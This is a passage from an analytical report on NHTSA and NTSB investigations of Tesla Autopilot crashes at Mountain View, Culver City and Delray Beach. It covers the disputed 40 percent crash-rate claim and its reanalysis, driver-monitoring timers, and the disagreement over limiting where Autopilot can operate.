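However, people adapt to penalties. A driver who learns that the third warning locks him out can avoid even the first by touching the wheel every 90 seconds. He would then satisfy the monitoring more often without necessarily watching the road more. The update was an improvement for drivers who had been waiting for each alert and then touching the wheel to dismiss it, but its value for other drivers was uncertain.

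### The 40 percent claim

NHTSA's closing report also said that the crash rate of Tesla vehicles "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". The statement was unrelated to this reasoning but drew wide publicity. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted it the same day, according to The Robot Report.

NHTSA had divided the number of crashes with airbag deployments by the miles driven, before and after Autosteer was installed. According to a footnote, the second figure covers all miles after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on. The comparison could therefore show at most how crash rates changed around the time of the update, not how safe the cars were while Autopilot was steering.

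Tesla cited the figure again after a fatal Autopilot crash in March 2018. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Chief Contradicts Tesla Safety Claims on Autopilot* (2018) reported that NHTSA then called its calculation a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology". NHTSA had wanted to check whether cars with Autosteer were crashing more often. That was reasonable in a defect investigation, but such a rough check is weak evidence of a benefit.

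The arithmetic was also flawed. Quality Control Systems Corp., a small data-analysis company in Maryland, asked NHTSA for the underlying data in February 2017. NHTSA refused, saying release would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The company sued and received the data in November 2018, after a court ruled against the agency's position. It published its findings in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

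For each car, Tesla had supplied up to two odometer readings, the last before the installation and the first after it. The true mileage at installation was known only when the two readings matched. The table shows how NHTSA's method treated the cars. It omits 135 cars with other gaps in their records, which hardly affect the totals.

| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Airbag crashes and miles before | Airbag crashes and miles after |
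|---|---|---|---|
| Both present and equal | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million |
| Both present, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million |
| Only the reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million |

Across all 43,781 cars, NHTSA counted 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles before installation and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it. The rate fell 39 percent, from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles. But 18 of the 86 earlier crashes came from groups of cars for which NHTSA had counted no miles before installation, so they raised the earlier crash rate without adding any miles to it. Without those 18 crashes, the fall is about 22 percent.

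The cars with a gap between their mileage readings pose another problem, because NHTSA left the miles driven during the gap out of both periods. Those miles total roughly 58 million, 2.6 times the "before" mileage that NHTSA counted for these cars. The crash rate in this group rose by about 60 percent if all the missing miles came before installation, and fell by about 77 percent if they all came afterwards. The true figure lies somewhere between and can't be narrowed down from the totals. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the missing miles were concentrated among cars with the least recorded mileage before installation, which suggests that NHTSA's method overstated the earlier crash rate.

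Only the 5,714 cars with matching readings had complete mileage for both periods. Their crash rate rose by 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This is the best-known result of the reanalysis, but it does not show that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous. The group is 13 percent of the total and was not a random sample, and the figures again cover all miles, not just those driven on Autopilot. The company also found that, in its statistical model, cars with more miles were less likely to have crashed. It acknowledged that this might mean the data were too inaccurate to use with confidence.

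Two other biases affect the comparison in opposite directions. Cars scrapped after a crash before Autopilot became available never entered the data, so the earlier crash rate is probably too low, which makes Autosteer look worse than it should. Some of the earlier miles also predate automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning on these cars, so those features may account for part of any improvement. The Drive's *NHTSA’s Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked* raised this second objection to the 40 percent figure. NHTSA could have partly addressed it by comparing the cars with the same models sold without Autopilot, but it asked Tesla only about cars that had it.

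Tesla replied that the reanalysis had "dismissed" data, according to Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit*. Randy Whitfield, who did the reanalysis, answered that he had accounted for all 43,781 vehicles. Both had a point, because Whitfield sorted and tabulated the whole fleet but took his 59 percent figure from the small group with matching readings. NHTSA told Autocar only that it was reviewing the report "with interest". The reanalysis discredits the 40 percent figure, but there is no reliable figure in either direction to replace it.

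### Why the two agencies disagreed

NHTSA investigated whether the cars had a defect that would justify forcing a recall. It looked for a trend across many crashes and compared Tesla with other manufacturers, and it had to expect a court challenge if it ordered a recall. The NTSB investigated what had caused a single crash and how to prevent similar ones. It could make recommendations without a minimum number of failures, and if every manufacturer shared a weakness, it had reason to address them all.

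The agencies therefore weighed the same facts differently. NHTSA listed restricting a Level 2 system on unsuitable roads as something designers should "consider" and noted that Autopilot did not do so, but did not pursue the point. The NTSB treated the missing restriction as a central problem. Writing after firmware 8 was in use, it also observed that drivers could still use Autopilot outside its intended domain.

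The agencies' different questions only partly explain their different conclusions. Foreseeable inattention was also within NHTSA's remit under the 1975 ruling, and on that issue the agencies nearly contradicted each other. NHTSA thought Tesla appeared to have addressed the risk of misuse, whereas the NTSB concluded that Autopilot's monitoring of the driver was ineffective. They differed partly because the NTSB was judging firmware 7.1, the version in Brown's car, while NHTSA gave Tesla credit for the strikeout. They also disagreed about how much a manufacturer must do once it knows that drivers will stop watching the road. NHTSA had reserved the right to revisit the matter, and in 2021 it opened a second investigation.

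## The Mountain View crash, 2018

Fourteen months after NHTSA closed its investigation, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane and hit the end of a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California. The driver, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple, died in hospital a few hours later. In the Williston crash, Autopilot had failed to react to a truck in the car's path, but this time it steered the car out of its lane. Huang had already experienced the same fault at the same place. The NTSB published its findings in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

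### The last six seconds

On Friday 23 March 2018, Huang took his son to preschool and set off for work at 8:59 a.m. By 9:27 he was heading south on US Highway 101 in the second lane from the left, a carpool lane. He had set the cruise speed to 75 mph, 10 mph above the limit, and chosen the shortest following distance. The car was travelling at about 64 mph, roughly 83 feet behind a sedan.

The lane to his left was an exit for State Route 85. A gore, a triangle of pavement not meant for traffic, separated the two lanes. White lines bounded it, but the space inside was unmarked. It widened to about 17.5 feet over a length of 630 feet. The barrier stood at the far end, behind a crash attenuator, a cushion that collapses to absorb an impact. The table follows the car's log.

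| Time before impact | Distance to attenuator | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 s | 560 ft | 64 mph | Autosteer turns the wheel 5.6 degrees left, towards the gore; from about here on, the car detects no hands on the wheel |
| 4.9 s | 466 ft | 63 mph | TACC still detects the sedan, 80 feet ahead |
| 3.9 s | 375 ft | 62 mph | The car is in the middle of the gore; TACC detects no vehicle ahead and starts to accelerate towards 75 mph |
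| 0 s | 0 ft | 71 mph | Impact; Huang has neither braked nor steered away |

The acceleration was normal for TACC on an apparently clear road. The forward collision warning gave no alert and the automatic emergency braking did not activate. Like most manufacturers, Tesla had designed these systems to recognise vehicles, and NHTSA's tests used only vehicle-shaped targets at up to 45 mph. Autopilot also did not warn Huang that the car was driving through a gore.

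Investigators could not establish exactly why Autosteer turned left. The line between Huang's lane and the gore was worn and faded along the first half of the gore, while the line on the far side was easier to see. Tesla's engineers thought the software had briefly lost its prediction of the lane, had picked up the stronger line on the far side, or both. The sun was shining towards the camera, but investigators who drove the route four days later found only minor glare and could see the lines. The NTSB therefore attributed the error to the limitations of Autopilot's vision software. Tesla had released an update to that software on 14 March, but 13 attempts to send it to Huang's car failed because of a poor connection. The NTSB did not know whether the update would have prevented the crash.

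Huang had less time to react than Brown had at Williston, but still enough to stop. Under the braking assumptions used for Williston, a car at 64 mph stops in about 340 feet, so Huang could have looked away for roughly two and a half seconds after Autosteer turned and still have stopped short of the attenuator. Three seconds might have been too long. Steering back into the lane, as he had done before, would have been quicker than stopping.

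### A fault the driver knew about

Huang's family and a friend told investigators that Autopilot had steered left into this gore many times. On 19 March, four days before the crash, Huang texted a friend that it "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The NTSB looked for such incidents in 15 days of his morning commutes. The log contained no GPS positions, so investigators estimated locations from his usual route and timing. They found two likely incidents, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times, Autosteer turned left near the gore and Huang, whose hands the car had detected on the wheel, steered back within two seconds.

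He also knew more about Autopilot than many owners. He had received the car in November 2017, watched videos about the system and belonged to an online owners' group. His wife remembered that someone had told him to keep his hands on the wheel.

A driver who knows a system's weakness still has to guard against it every time it appears. Tesla's position depended on drivers doing this. It told the NTSB that limits on where Autopilot can operate did not apply to a Level 2 system, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". Huang's history partly supports this reliance on drivers, since he was ready for the fault on at least two mornings. But if the fault appeared twice in every 15 commutes, as in the data the NTSB examined, a driver who caught it nine times out of ten would still miss it about once in 75 commutes, or once in less than four months of working days.

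Knowing about a dangerous spot also helps only if the driver realises he has reached it. A driver absorbed in another task may lose track of where he is on a familiar road, and there is good evidence that Huang was absorbed in one.

### The phone game

Investigators recovered logs from the iPhone that Apple had issued to Huang for work. A strategy game was active during the trip and was the frontmost application when the car crashed. In the last 11.5 minutes, the phone used an average of 204 kilobytes of data a minute, close to the NTSB's estimate of 200 for online gaming. It had averaged less than one kilobyte a minute overnight, while idle. Huang did not make or receive any calls or texts on the way to work.

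The NTSB concluded that the game had most likely distracted him. The logs do not show whether he was holding the phone, and his wife said that he loved games but never played while driving. But the game had been active between 9 and 10 a.m. on every weekday that week, while he was on his way to work with Autopilot on.

The logs show that the game was active at 9:03 a.m. on 19 March, and that later on the same commute Huang had his hands on the wheel and corrected the steering fault at the gore. He may have been playing on the easier stretches and taking the wheel for the difficult one, then misjudged it or forgot on the morning of the crash. The logs cannot confirm this, but it would explain how a driver who knew about the fault and had twice corrected it could fail to react the next time.

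### Hands on the wheel, compared with Williston

Huang's trip lasted 28 and a half minutes. Autopilot was on for more than three-quarters of it, including the last 18 minutes and 55 seconds without a break. The car displayed two visual alerts in roughly the first four minutes of that final stretch, one of which was followed by an audible warning. It gave none in the last 15 minutes, although Huang's hands came off the wheel several times for more than 10 seconds. The car detected no turning force on the wheel for 43 percent of the last minute.

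| | Williston, 2016 | Mountain View, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Autopilot time with hands detected | 1.1 percent | About 66 percent |
| Visual alerts | 7 | 2 |
| Alerts that reached a chime | 6 | 1 |
| Wait before a visual alert above 45 mph | 1 to 5 minutes, longer behind another vehicle | 3 minutes behind another vehicle |
| Lockout | None | After three audible alerts within an hour |

Firmware 8 introduced the three-minute wait. The 2020 report describes the strikeout more clearly than the earlier documents. Only audible alerts counted, and after the third within an hour, Autosteer stayed off until the driver switched the car off and on again. Huang had received one audible alert.

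Huang kept his hands on the wheel far more than Brown did, as Tesla wanted drivers to do with the new firmware. But comparing two men on two trips cannot show that the firmware caused the difference. Huang may have been in the habit of holding the wheel, or he may have held it because he had seen Autosteer fail.

The car still measured torque on the steering wheel after the firmware changes. In the last minute it detected Huang's hands more than half the time, yet his phone data suggest that he was playing a game. (The phone data are averaged over 11.5 minutes, so they can't be matched to the wheel data second by second.) At Williston, the car detected little hand contact, but Brown may have been watching the road with his hands in his lap. At Mountain View, Huang's hands were often on the wheel while his attention appears to have been elsewhere. This is stronger evidence than Williston for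 the NTSB's view that torque is a poor measure of engagement.

Shorter timers would not have solved the problem either. Huang's hands had been off the wheel for only about six seconds when he crashed, so even the United Nations rule's 15-second limit would not have triggered an alert. In June 2018, Tesla shortened the wait before an alert to between 60 seconds at 25 mph and 10 seconds at 90 mph, which is still too long to produce one in a crash like this.

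Two other changes in the June update addressed the fault more directly. The car would alert the driver immediately if it detected unusual lane lines and no hands on the wheel. It would also sound a chime and brake hard as it neared the end of the clear road ahead, giving up to 2.5 seconds' warning. Tesla intended this mainly to alert the driver and reduce the force of an impact, not to prevent every crash at highway speed.

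### How the NTSB explained the crash

The NTSB adopted its report on 25 February 2020. It found that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the gore because of system limitations, together with Huang's failure to respond. It concluded that he didn't respond because he was distracted, likely by the game, and relied too much on Autopilot. A contributing cause was the car's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement, which "facilitated the driver's complacency and inattentiveness".

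This statement is more critical of Autopilot than the one for Williston, which did not mention the system's failure to detect the truck. At Mountain View, Autosteer failed at its basic function of keeping the car in its lane.

By "facilitated," the NTSB meant that weak monitoring made it easier for Huang to stop paying attention, not that it made him pick up his phone. The logs from the whole week support this better than any single trip could, because they suggest a habit that Autopilot did little to interrupt, though they do not show that better monitoring would have broken it. People use phones in ordinary cars too. A national survey in 2018 estimated that 9.7 percent of drivers were using one at a typical moment in daylight. But a strategy game that needs both eyes and at least one hand is much harder to play while steering, so Autopilot probably made this kind of distraction more practical.

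The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), a British professional body, disputed parts of this analysis in *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*. It argued that "distraction" means a diversion from a person's main task, so if driving was no longer Huang's main task, he was inattentive rather than distracted. The choice of word affects the remedy, because calling him distracted puts the focus on his phone, while calling him inattentive raises the question of why he felt able to stop supervising the car.

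CIEHF also rejected the NTSB's finding that familiarity with the vehicle was not a factor. The NTSB seems to have meant that Huang knew how to operate the car. CIEHF argued that familiarity may have led him to trust Autopilot too much. This is reasonable for his commute as a whole, and it fits the NTSB's reference to overreliance. It explains less about his behavior at the gore, where his experience had given him reason to trust Autopilot less.

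### The damaged barrier

Huang would probably have survived if the attenuator had been working. A Toyota Prius had crushed it on 12 March in a crash at more than 75 mph, which the driver survived. The California Highway Patrol failed to report the damage to Caltrans, the state transportation department, whose workers found it eight days later. They put out cones and a plastic barricade but did not replace the attenuator until 26 March, three days after Huang's crash. The NTSB blamed both agencies for the delay and said the damaged attenuator contributed to the severity of Huang's injuries, but not to the crash.

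Vehicles had struck the attenuator at least five times in the three years before Huang's crash, and another hit it two months later. The junction was evidently difficult for human drivers too.

### Tesla's account and its removal from the investigation

Tesla issued three public statements within three weeks of the crash. In the first, summarised by the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, the company said it had not yet been able to recover the car's logs. It blamed the severity of the crash on the attenuator, and the NTSB later agreed. Tesla also wrote that its customers had driven this stretch on Autopilot about 85,000 times since 2015 without any accident it knew of. That figure is weak evidence about the steering fault, because a trip on which the driver corrected the steering in time, as Huang did on 19 March, would count as accident-free.

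On 30 March, Tesla confirmed that Autopilot had been on. The company said that Huang had received "several visual and one audible hands-on warning" earlier in the drive and had taken no action despite about five seconds of clear view (Los Angeles Times, 2018).

Tesla issued its third statement after Huang's family had hired a law firm, and Korosec (2018) printed it in full in *Tesla Blames Driver in Latest Fatal Model X Crash*. Tesla said that Huang had told his family Autopilot was unreliable "in that exact location". It added that the crash could have happened only if he was not paying attention, "despite the car providing multiple warnings to do so".

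Much of this was accurate, including that Huang knew about the fault and did not react. But the "multiple warnings" were two visual alerts and one sound, all unrelated to the gore, and the last came at least 15 minutes before the crash. The third statement also left out that Autosteer had steered the car out of its lane and that TACC had then accelerated towards the barrier. Someone who read only this statement could easily conclude that Huang had ignored a warning about the hazard that killed him.

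Tesla was a party to the NTSB's investigation. Parties provide technical staff to help investigators and agree not to release information about the crash themselves. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, described the dispute in a letter to Elon Musk that the NTSB (2018) placed in its public file. On 6 April, after Tesla had released crash data once, he explained the rules to Musk by telephone, and Musk said that Tesla wanted to remain a party. The NTSB learned of the third statement on 11 April, and Sumwalt rang Musk that day to revoke Tesla's party status because the statement was incomplete and "speculated as to the cause" of the crash.

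Late that night, Tesla announced that it had withdrawn from the investigation, according to a Fortune timeline (2018). The next day, the NTSB said it had removed the company. The letter supports the NTSB's version, and Korosec (2018) reported in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* that Tesla had acted to pre-empt its removal.

Musk had defended the early releases in a tweet on 2 April that Fortune reproduced, calling the NTSB "an advisory body" and saying it would be unsafe not to publish critical crash data immediately. Sumwalt answered that the party agreement did not stop a company from acting quickly against a threat to public safety. Musk's argument would be more convincing if the April statement had warned other owners that Autosteer could leave its lane at a gore, but it described Huang's conduct instead.

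The removal meant Tesla might not see some of the investigators' information before publication, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Tesla, NTSB clash over Autopilot investigation* (2018). Tesla's legal department still answered the NTSB's technical questions, and the company remained a party to two other investigations.

### The nine new recommendations

| Number | Addressed to | Action requested |
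|---|---|---|
| H-20-1 | NHTSA | Test collision avoidance systems against common obstacles, such as roadside safety hardware and crossing vehicles |
| H-20-2 | NHTSA | Evaluate whether Autopilot's limits, foreseeable misuse and use outside its operational design domain pose an unreasonable risk, and enforce a remedy if it finds a defect |
| H-20-3 | NHTSA | Develop performance standards for driver monitoring in Level 2 cars, with SAE International |
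| H-20-4 | NHTSA | Require all new Level 2 passenger cars to meet those standards |
| H-20-5 | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Make employers more aware of the need to ban phone use at the wheel |
| H-20-6 | OSHA | Take more enforcement action against employers that ignore distracted driving |
| H-20-7 | SAE International | Develop the monitoring standards in H-20-3 with NHTSA |
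| H-20-8 | Apple, Google, HTC, Lenovo, LG, Motorola, Nokia, Samsung and Sony | Lock distracting phone functions by default when a vehicle is moving, except in an emergency |
| H-20-9 | Apple | Ban non-emergency phone use while driving in company vehicles, on company phones or for work |

The NTSB addressed H-20-8 to phone makers because voluntary tools had little effect. In 2017, Apple introduced a setting that blocks messages while the owner is driving, but a survey of iPhone owners found that only about one in five had set it to switch on automatically. A lock that is on by default would also cover the other owners, but the phone would have to distinguish a driver from a passenger, which is difficult. The NTSB described some possible methods, including a quick puzzle that a passenger can solve but a driver cannot. A lock might have stopped Huang from playing his game, but it would not keep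 a driver from reading a book or daydreaming.

Apple had no policy on phone use while driving. The NTSB cited figures from an employers' road-safety network showing that companies with a ban had fewer crashes, and that those that also blocked phones had fewer still. The bans may not account for the whole difference, because companies that adopt strict bans may be more careful in other ways. Huang was also commuting in his own car, and the NTSB said only that a strict policy "may have" prevented him from using the phone.

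The recommendations on monitoring standards went further than H-17-42, which had left the method to manufacturers. Research for NHTSA had already found that drivers were more attentive when a prompt came after two seconds of disengagement than after seven, and that a visual alert combined with sound or vibration worked better than a single type of alert. A monitoring standard was more relevant to the Mountain View crash than limits on where Autopilot could run, because US-101 was a divided highway with ramps and no cross-traffic, and a simple restriction by road type would have left Autopilot available there. The NTSB still repeated both H-17-41 and H-17-42 to Tesla.

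In H-20-2, the NTSB in effect asked NHTSA to redo the investigation it had closed in 2017. According to the NTSB, NHTSA had not assessed whether Autopilot's alerts worked, how much drivers misused the system, or the likely consequences of using it outside the intended domain. The NTSB called NHTSA's general approach to automated vehicles "misguided" because it relied on waiting for problems to occur.

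The NTSB thought Tesla's driving logs could show how often drivers misused Autopilot. It had asked the company for any studies of how people behaved with the system on, and Tesla's lawyers replied, "we don't have any data analysis on user habits".

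## Culver City, Delray Beach and the response to the NTSB, 2018–2021

Before its Mountain View report, the NTSB published shorter briefs on two other Autopilot crashes. In Culver City, California, a Tesla hit a parked fire truck on a freeway suitable for Autopilot. In Delray Beach, Florida, a Tesla drove under a trailer that was crossing a highway unsuitable for Autopilot. The Delray Beach crash was so similar to the Williston crash that it drew attention back to the NTSB's 2017 recommendations, to which Tesla had never officially replied.

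### Culver City: the car ahead moves aside

On 22 January 2018, two months before Huang's crash, a 2014 Model S was heading south in the carpool lane of Interstate 405. A fire truck responding to an earlier collision on the other side of the freeway was parked diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights flashing. Traffic was heavy, and the Tesla was following a large SUV or pickup. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) gives the sequence of events from the car's log.

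| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 min 41 s | From here on, the car detects no hands on the wheel |
| 7 to 4 s | The Tesla travels at 21 mph while the gap to the lead vehicle shrinks from 148 to 108 feet |
| 4 to 3 s | The lead vehicle moves right and exposes the fire truck; TACC starts to accelerate towards its set speed of 80 mph |
| 0.49 s | The car detects a stationary object and gives a collision warning |
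| 0 s | Impact at 30.9 mph, with no braking by the car or the driver |

Nobody was hurt. The warning came when the car was about 22 feet from the truck, too late for anyone to use it.

The NTSB calls this a cut-out scenario. When the lead vehicle leaves the lane, TACC speeds up, as it did at Mountain View, while the car has only a few seconds to recognise a stationary object. Tesla's automatic braking also needed camera and radar data to match, and an unusually shaped object could delay that match. Other manufacturers' cars shared the weakness. Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme, tested ten models in 2018 and found cut-outs challenging, and several models did badly in tests with stationary vehicles.

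Tesla's manual warned that TACC might not brake for a stationary vehicle after the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, "especially" above 50 mph. The driver had not read it, and even if he had, he might still have felt safe at 21 mph because the warning emphasized higher speeds.

The Culver City driver had owned the car for about six months and thought Autopilot was reliable. He said its name was inaccurate, though, because the car did not fully drive itself. He most liked to use it in the carpool lane, where other cars do not usually change lanes. He told investigators that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and he told a police officer that the radio had distracted him. A witness thought he was looking down at a phone or another device. His phone records showed no calls or texts but could not show whether he was using an app.

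An attentive driver probably could have stopped. Under the braking assumptions used for Williston, a driver who reacted as soon as the lead vehicle moved would have needed about 85 feet to stop, allowing for the car's acceleration, and had at least 110. Looking away for a second or two would have used up the difference. A driver watching the road could also have taken the slowing vehicle ahead as a clue.

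Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the trip, and the car detected hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of that time (about 4.5 percent). In the last 14 minutes it displayed four visual alerts, and only the first progressed to a chime. After that, the driver responded to the written message before the chime, so he stayed well short of the three audible alerts that would have locked him out of Autopilot.

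These figures may understate his contact with the wheel. He said he rested his hand on his knee and touched the bottom of the wheel lightly, because holding it sometimes switched Autopilot off. Tesla told the NTSB during the Mountain View investigation that a light touch does not always register.

The timer was also at its most lenient in the Culver City crash. Between 8 and 25 mph, the firmware waited ten minutes before the first alert. A later version cut this to two minutes, which would have produced an alert about 100 seconds before the crash. If the driver had touched the wheel and then resumed eating his breakfast, the next alert would have been due only after the crash.

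The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond, due to inattention and overreliance on Autopilot; his use of the system against Tesla's guidance; and Autopilot's design, which "permitted the driver to disengage from the driving task." In the Williston crash, the agency had listed the design only as a contributing factor.

### Delray Beach: Williston again

On 1 March 2019, shortly before dawn, a 2018 Model 3 was heading south on US-441 in Delray Beach at 69 mph, 14 mph above the limit. A truck leaving a farm slowed but did not stop at a stop sign, then pulled across the highway at about 11 mph to turn left. The car hit the side of its trailer, lost its roof and coasted for another 1,680 feet. The car's driver, a 50-year-old man on his way to work, died. The truck driver felt a push, found debris but no car, and reported a hit-and-run.

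According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, published in January 2020, the car's driver switched on TACC 12.3 seconds before the crash and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, so he had let go, or nearly let go, about two seconds after switching on Autosteer.

| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
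|---|---|---|
| Car | 2015 Model S | 2018 Model 3, with newer sensors, including eight cameras |
| Road | Divided highway with junctions and driveways | Divided highway with 34 side roads and driveways in five miles |
| Hazard | Truck turning left across the car's lanes | Truck crossing the car's lanes to turn left |
| Speed and limit | 74 mph in a 65 zone | 69 mph in a 55 zone |
| Detection of the trailer | No sign of any in the data | Camera did not track it consistently; radar and camera never agreed |
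| Collision warning or automatic braking | None | None |
| Braking or steering by the driver | None | None |
| Autopilot on without a break before impact | About 6 minutes | 9.9 seconds |
| Wait before the first hands-off alert | 1 to 5 minutes | About 25 seconds |

In almost three years, Tesla had replaced the hardware and cut the longest wait before an alert by more than 90 percent at this speed, but neither change prevented the crash. Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed its collision warning or automatic braking for crossing traffic, which was also true in 2016. The alert timer had been running for less than eight seconds, so even the 15-second limit in the United Nations rule would not have triggered an alert.

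The drivers in the two crashes had different amounts of time to react. At Williston, the truck and the car were within sight of each other for up to 10.4 seconds. At Delray Beach, security video shows the truck beginning to cross after another car passed in front of it about four seconds before the impact. Under the same braking assumptions, a car traveling at 69 mph needs about 380 feet to stop, a distance it covers in 3.7 seconds at that speed. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action. That is plausible, since the truck never stopped at the sign and even partial braking might have let the trailer clear the lane, but the driver would have had little time to spare. At the 55 mph limit, the car would have needed about 265 feet to stop.

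The NTSB attributed the driver's inattention to overreliance on automation, as it had with Brown, but the evidence is weaker at Delray Beach. Brown's log covered 37 minutes of hands-off driving, whereas Autosteer had been on for less than ten seconds at Delray Beach, too short a time for vigilance to decline. The driver had owned the car for only about three months, and his wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car. He may have switched it on to attend to something else, which would be a kind of overreliance, but the data do not show what he was doing, and phone records show no call or text.

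As before, the NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, with Autopilot's permissive design contributing. It added two contributing factors. Tesla had not restricted the system to suitable roads and conditions, and NHTSA had not developed a way to verify that manufacturers set such limits.

Recommendation H-17-42, on monitoring, is relevant mainly to the Culver City crash, and H-17-41, on limiting where the system works, mainly to the Delray Beach crash. A restriction by road type would have made no difference at Culver City, because Interstate 405 is a divided freeway, which Tesla considered appropriate for Autopilot. Better monitoring would have had nearly four minutes to prompt the driver. At Delray Beach it would have had less than eight seconds, enough for a camera that prompts the driver within two or three seconds but not for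 any timer based on the steering wheel. A restriction by road type would have kept Autosteer off altogether there.

### Five replies and one silence

The NTSB publishes a status for each of its recommendations. "Open" means the recipient has not finished the recommended action, and a second phrase gives the NTSB's assessment of the response so far. Recipients have 90 days to reply.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Status |
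|---|---|---|
| H-17-41 and H-17-42 | Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo | Open, Acceptable Response (January 2020) |
| H-17-41 and H-17-42 | Tesla | Open, Await Response (January 2020); Open, Unacceptable Response (February 2020) |
| H-17-38, verifying the limits | NHTSA | Open, Unacceptable Response (August 2018) |

The five other manufacturers described their current systems and what they were doing to reduce misuse and keep drivers engaged. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the NTSB had accepted answers from manufacturers including Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW. Tesla had sent nothing to the officials who handle recommendations, which an NTSB spokesman said was "not the norm."

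An acceptable response shows that a company engaged with the request and had a credible plan, but not that its cars kept drivers attentive. The plans the NTSB accepted on H-17-42 included "consideration" of better monitoring techniques, and in 2017 all five companies had sold models that relied on steering-wheel torque, as Tesla did.

Tesla, meanwhile, changed its cars without replying to the NTSB's recommendations. It gave investigators a diagram of its revised alert timings, later adjusted the steering-wheel sensing, and in 2021 began to use a camera inside the cabin, according to BloombergQuint's *Tesla Criticized for Not Responding to Accident Investigators*. These changes partly met H-17-42. Tesla did not act on H-17-41 or reply to it, although its answers in the Mountain View investigation made its objection clear.

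The company-level grades in the table are the last the NTSB gave in its reports on these crashes. In August 2026, the agency's web page *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still listed both recommendations but gave no status for individual companies. It listed a closure in September 2024, which seems to refer to H-17-43, the request to two industry associations.

### Criticism from the board

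The NTSB's criticism grew sharper over these years. In Senate testimony drafted in November 2019, the NTSB (2019) warned that names such as Autopilot, Nissan's ProPilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist "can add to public confusion" about what the cars can do. Three months later, the Mountain View report said that Tesla had "created a system designed to fail" by relying entirely on drivers to stay attentive and to judge where the system was safe.

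Jennifer Homendy, then a board member, mainly criticized NHTSA. In a statement attached to the NTSB report and joined by Sumwalt and the three other members, she wrote that the agency was ignoring the Level 2 systems already on the road, and that waiting for grounds for a recall often led to deaths.

On 25 October 2021 Homendy, by then the NTSB's chair, wrote to Elon Musk. Her letter, quoted in Jalopnik's *Are The Feds Actually Thinking About Regulating Tesla?*, began with the date of the two recommendations, four years earlier. Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate* reports that she noted the five other manufacturers had replied and Tesla had not.

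By then Tesla was letting some owners test Full Self-Driving, its more capable Level 2 system, on public roads. PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* reported that Homendy objected to Tesla doing so "without first addressing the very design shortcomings" behind three fatal crashes. The NTSB had asked Tesla to restrict its automation to suitable roads, but the company was extending it to more difficult ones. Tesla still said publicly that both products were driver-assistance systems and that drivers must always pay attention.

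### Should road type limit Autopilot?

Tesla based its case on the definition of Level 2. It had told the NTSB that the driver determines the acceptable operating environment, and that Autopilot "can be safely used on divided and undivided roads" by a driver who remains attentive and ready to take control. The argument has some logic, since ordinary cruise control also works on any road and the driver is expected to decide where to use it. If the driver is responsible for seeing the crossing truck, the car's inability to detect it need not be dangerous.

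The NTSB interprets the same SAE standard differently. In its reading, a Level 2 system has a limited operational design domain, which the manufacturer should define. Tesla had done so in its owner's manual, which, according to the NTSB, described Autopilot as designed for limited-access highways without cross traffic. US-441 did not fit that description, because it had cross traffic at 34 points in five miles. It did have a median, so it would have met the looser description that Tesla gave NHTSA in 2016, a highway with a centre divider.

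The Delray Beach crash is evidence against letting drivers choose where to use Autopilot. The driver took that road to work every day and knew about its junctions, so a lack of local knowledge cannot explain his choice. Tesla's claim that Autopilot is safe if the driver remains attentive is also almost impossible to disprove, because a crash like this one becomes evidence that the driver was inattentive. The practical question is how often drivers are inattentive, and Tesla had told the NTSB that it had no data analysis on their habits.

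In its first reply on H-17-38, NHTSA (2018) said that it had no plans to develop a verification method and would use its defect powers if it found a safety-related trend or incidents in which a system "did not perform as designed". The second condition could not have applied to the Delray Beach crash, because the systems performed as Tesla had designed them.

NHTSA (2020) set out a fuller case in a letter to Sumwalt that June:

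- The conditions for which a system is designed include speed, weather, light and traffic as well as road type.
- Level 2 systems differ widely, and manufacturers can change them after sale through software updates.
- Federal standards must by law be objective and practicable, and one that covered all these systems and conditions would be "extraordinarily challenging, if not impossible".
- A car that works only on mapped roads would not switch its system on at a test track, so engineers could not safely test its other limits there.
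- Level 2 systems in any case rely on a fully attentive driver.

The first three points are reasonable objections to a single method for every condition, which H-17-38 literally requested, but they are much weaker against a check on road type alone. A tester could drive to a road with junctions and try to switch the system on. Tesla's cars had used map data to cap Autopilot's speed by type of road since at least 2016, and the NTSB found that Level 2 cars could tell whether a road was within their domain. A manufacturer could solve the test-track problem by supplying a car with the map restriction disabled.

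The last point assumes what is in dispute. NHTSA itself had written in 2017 that manufacturers must design with the inattentive driver in mind.

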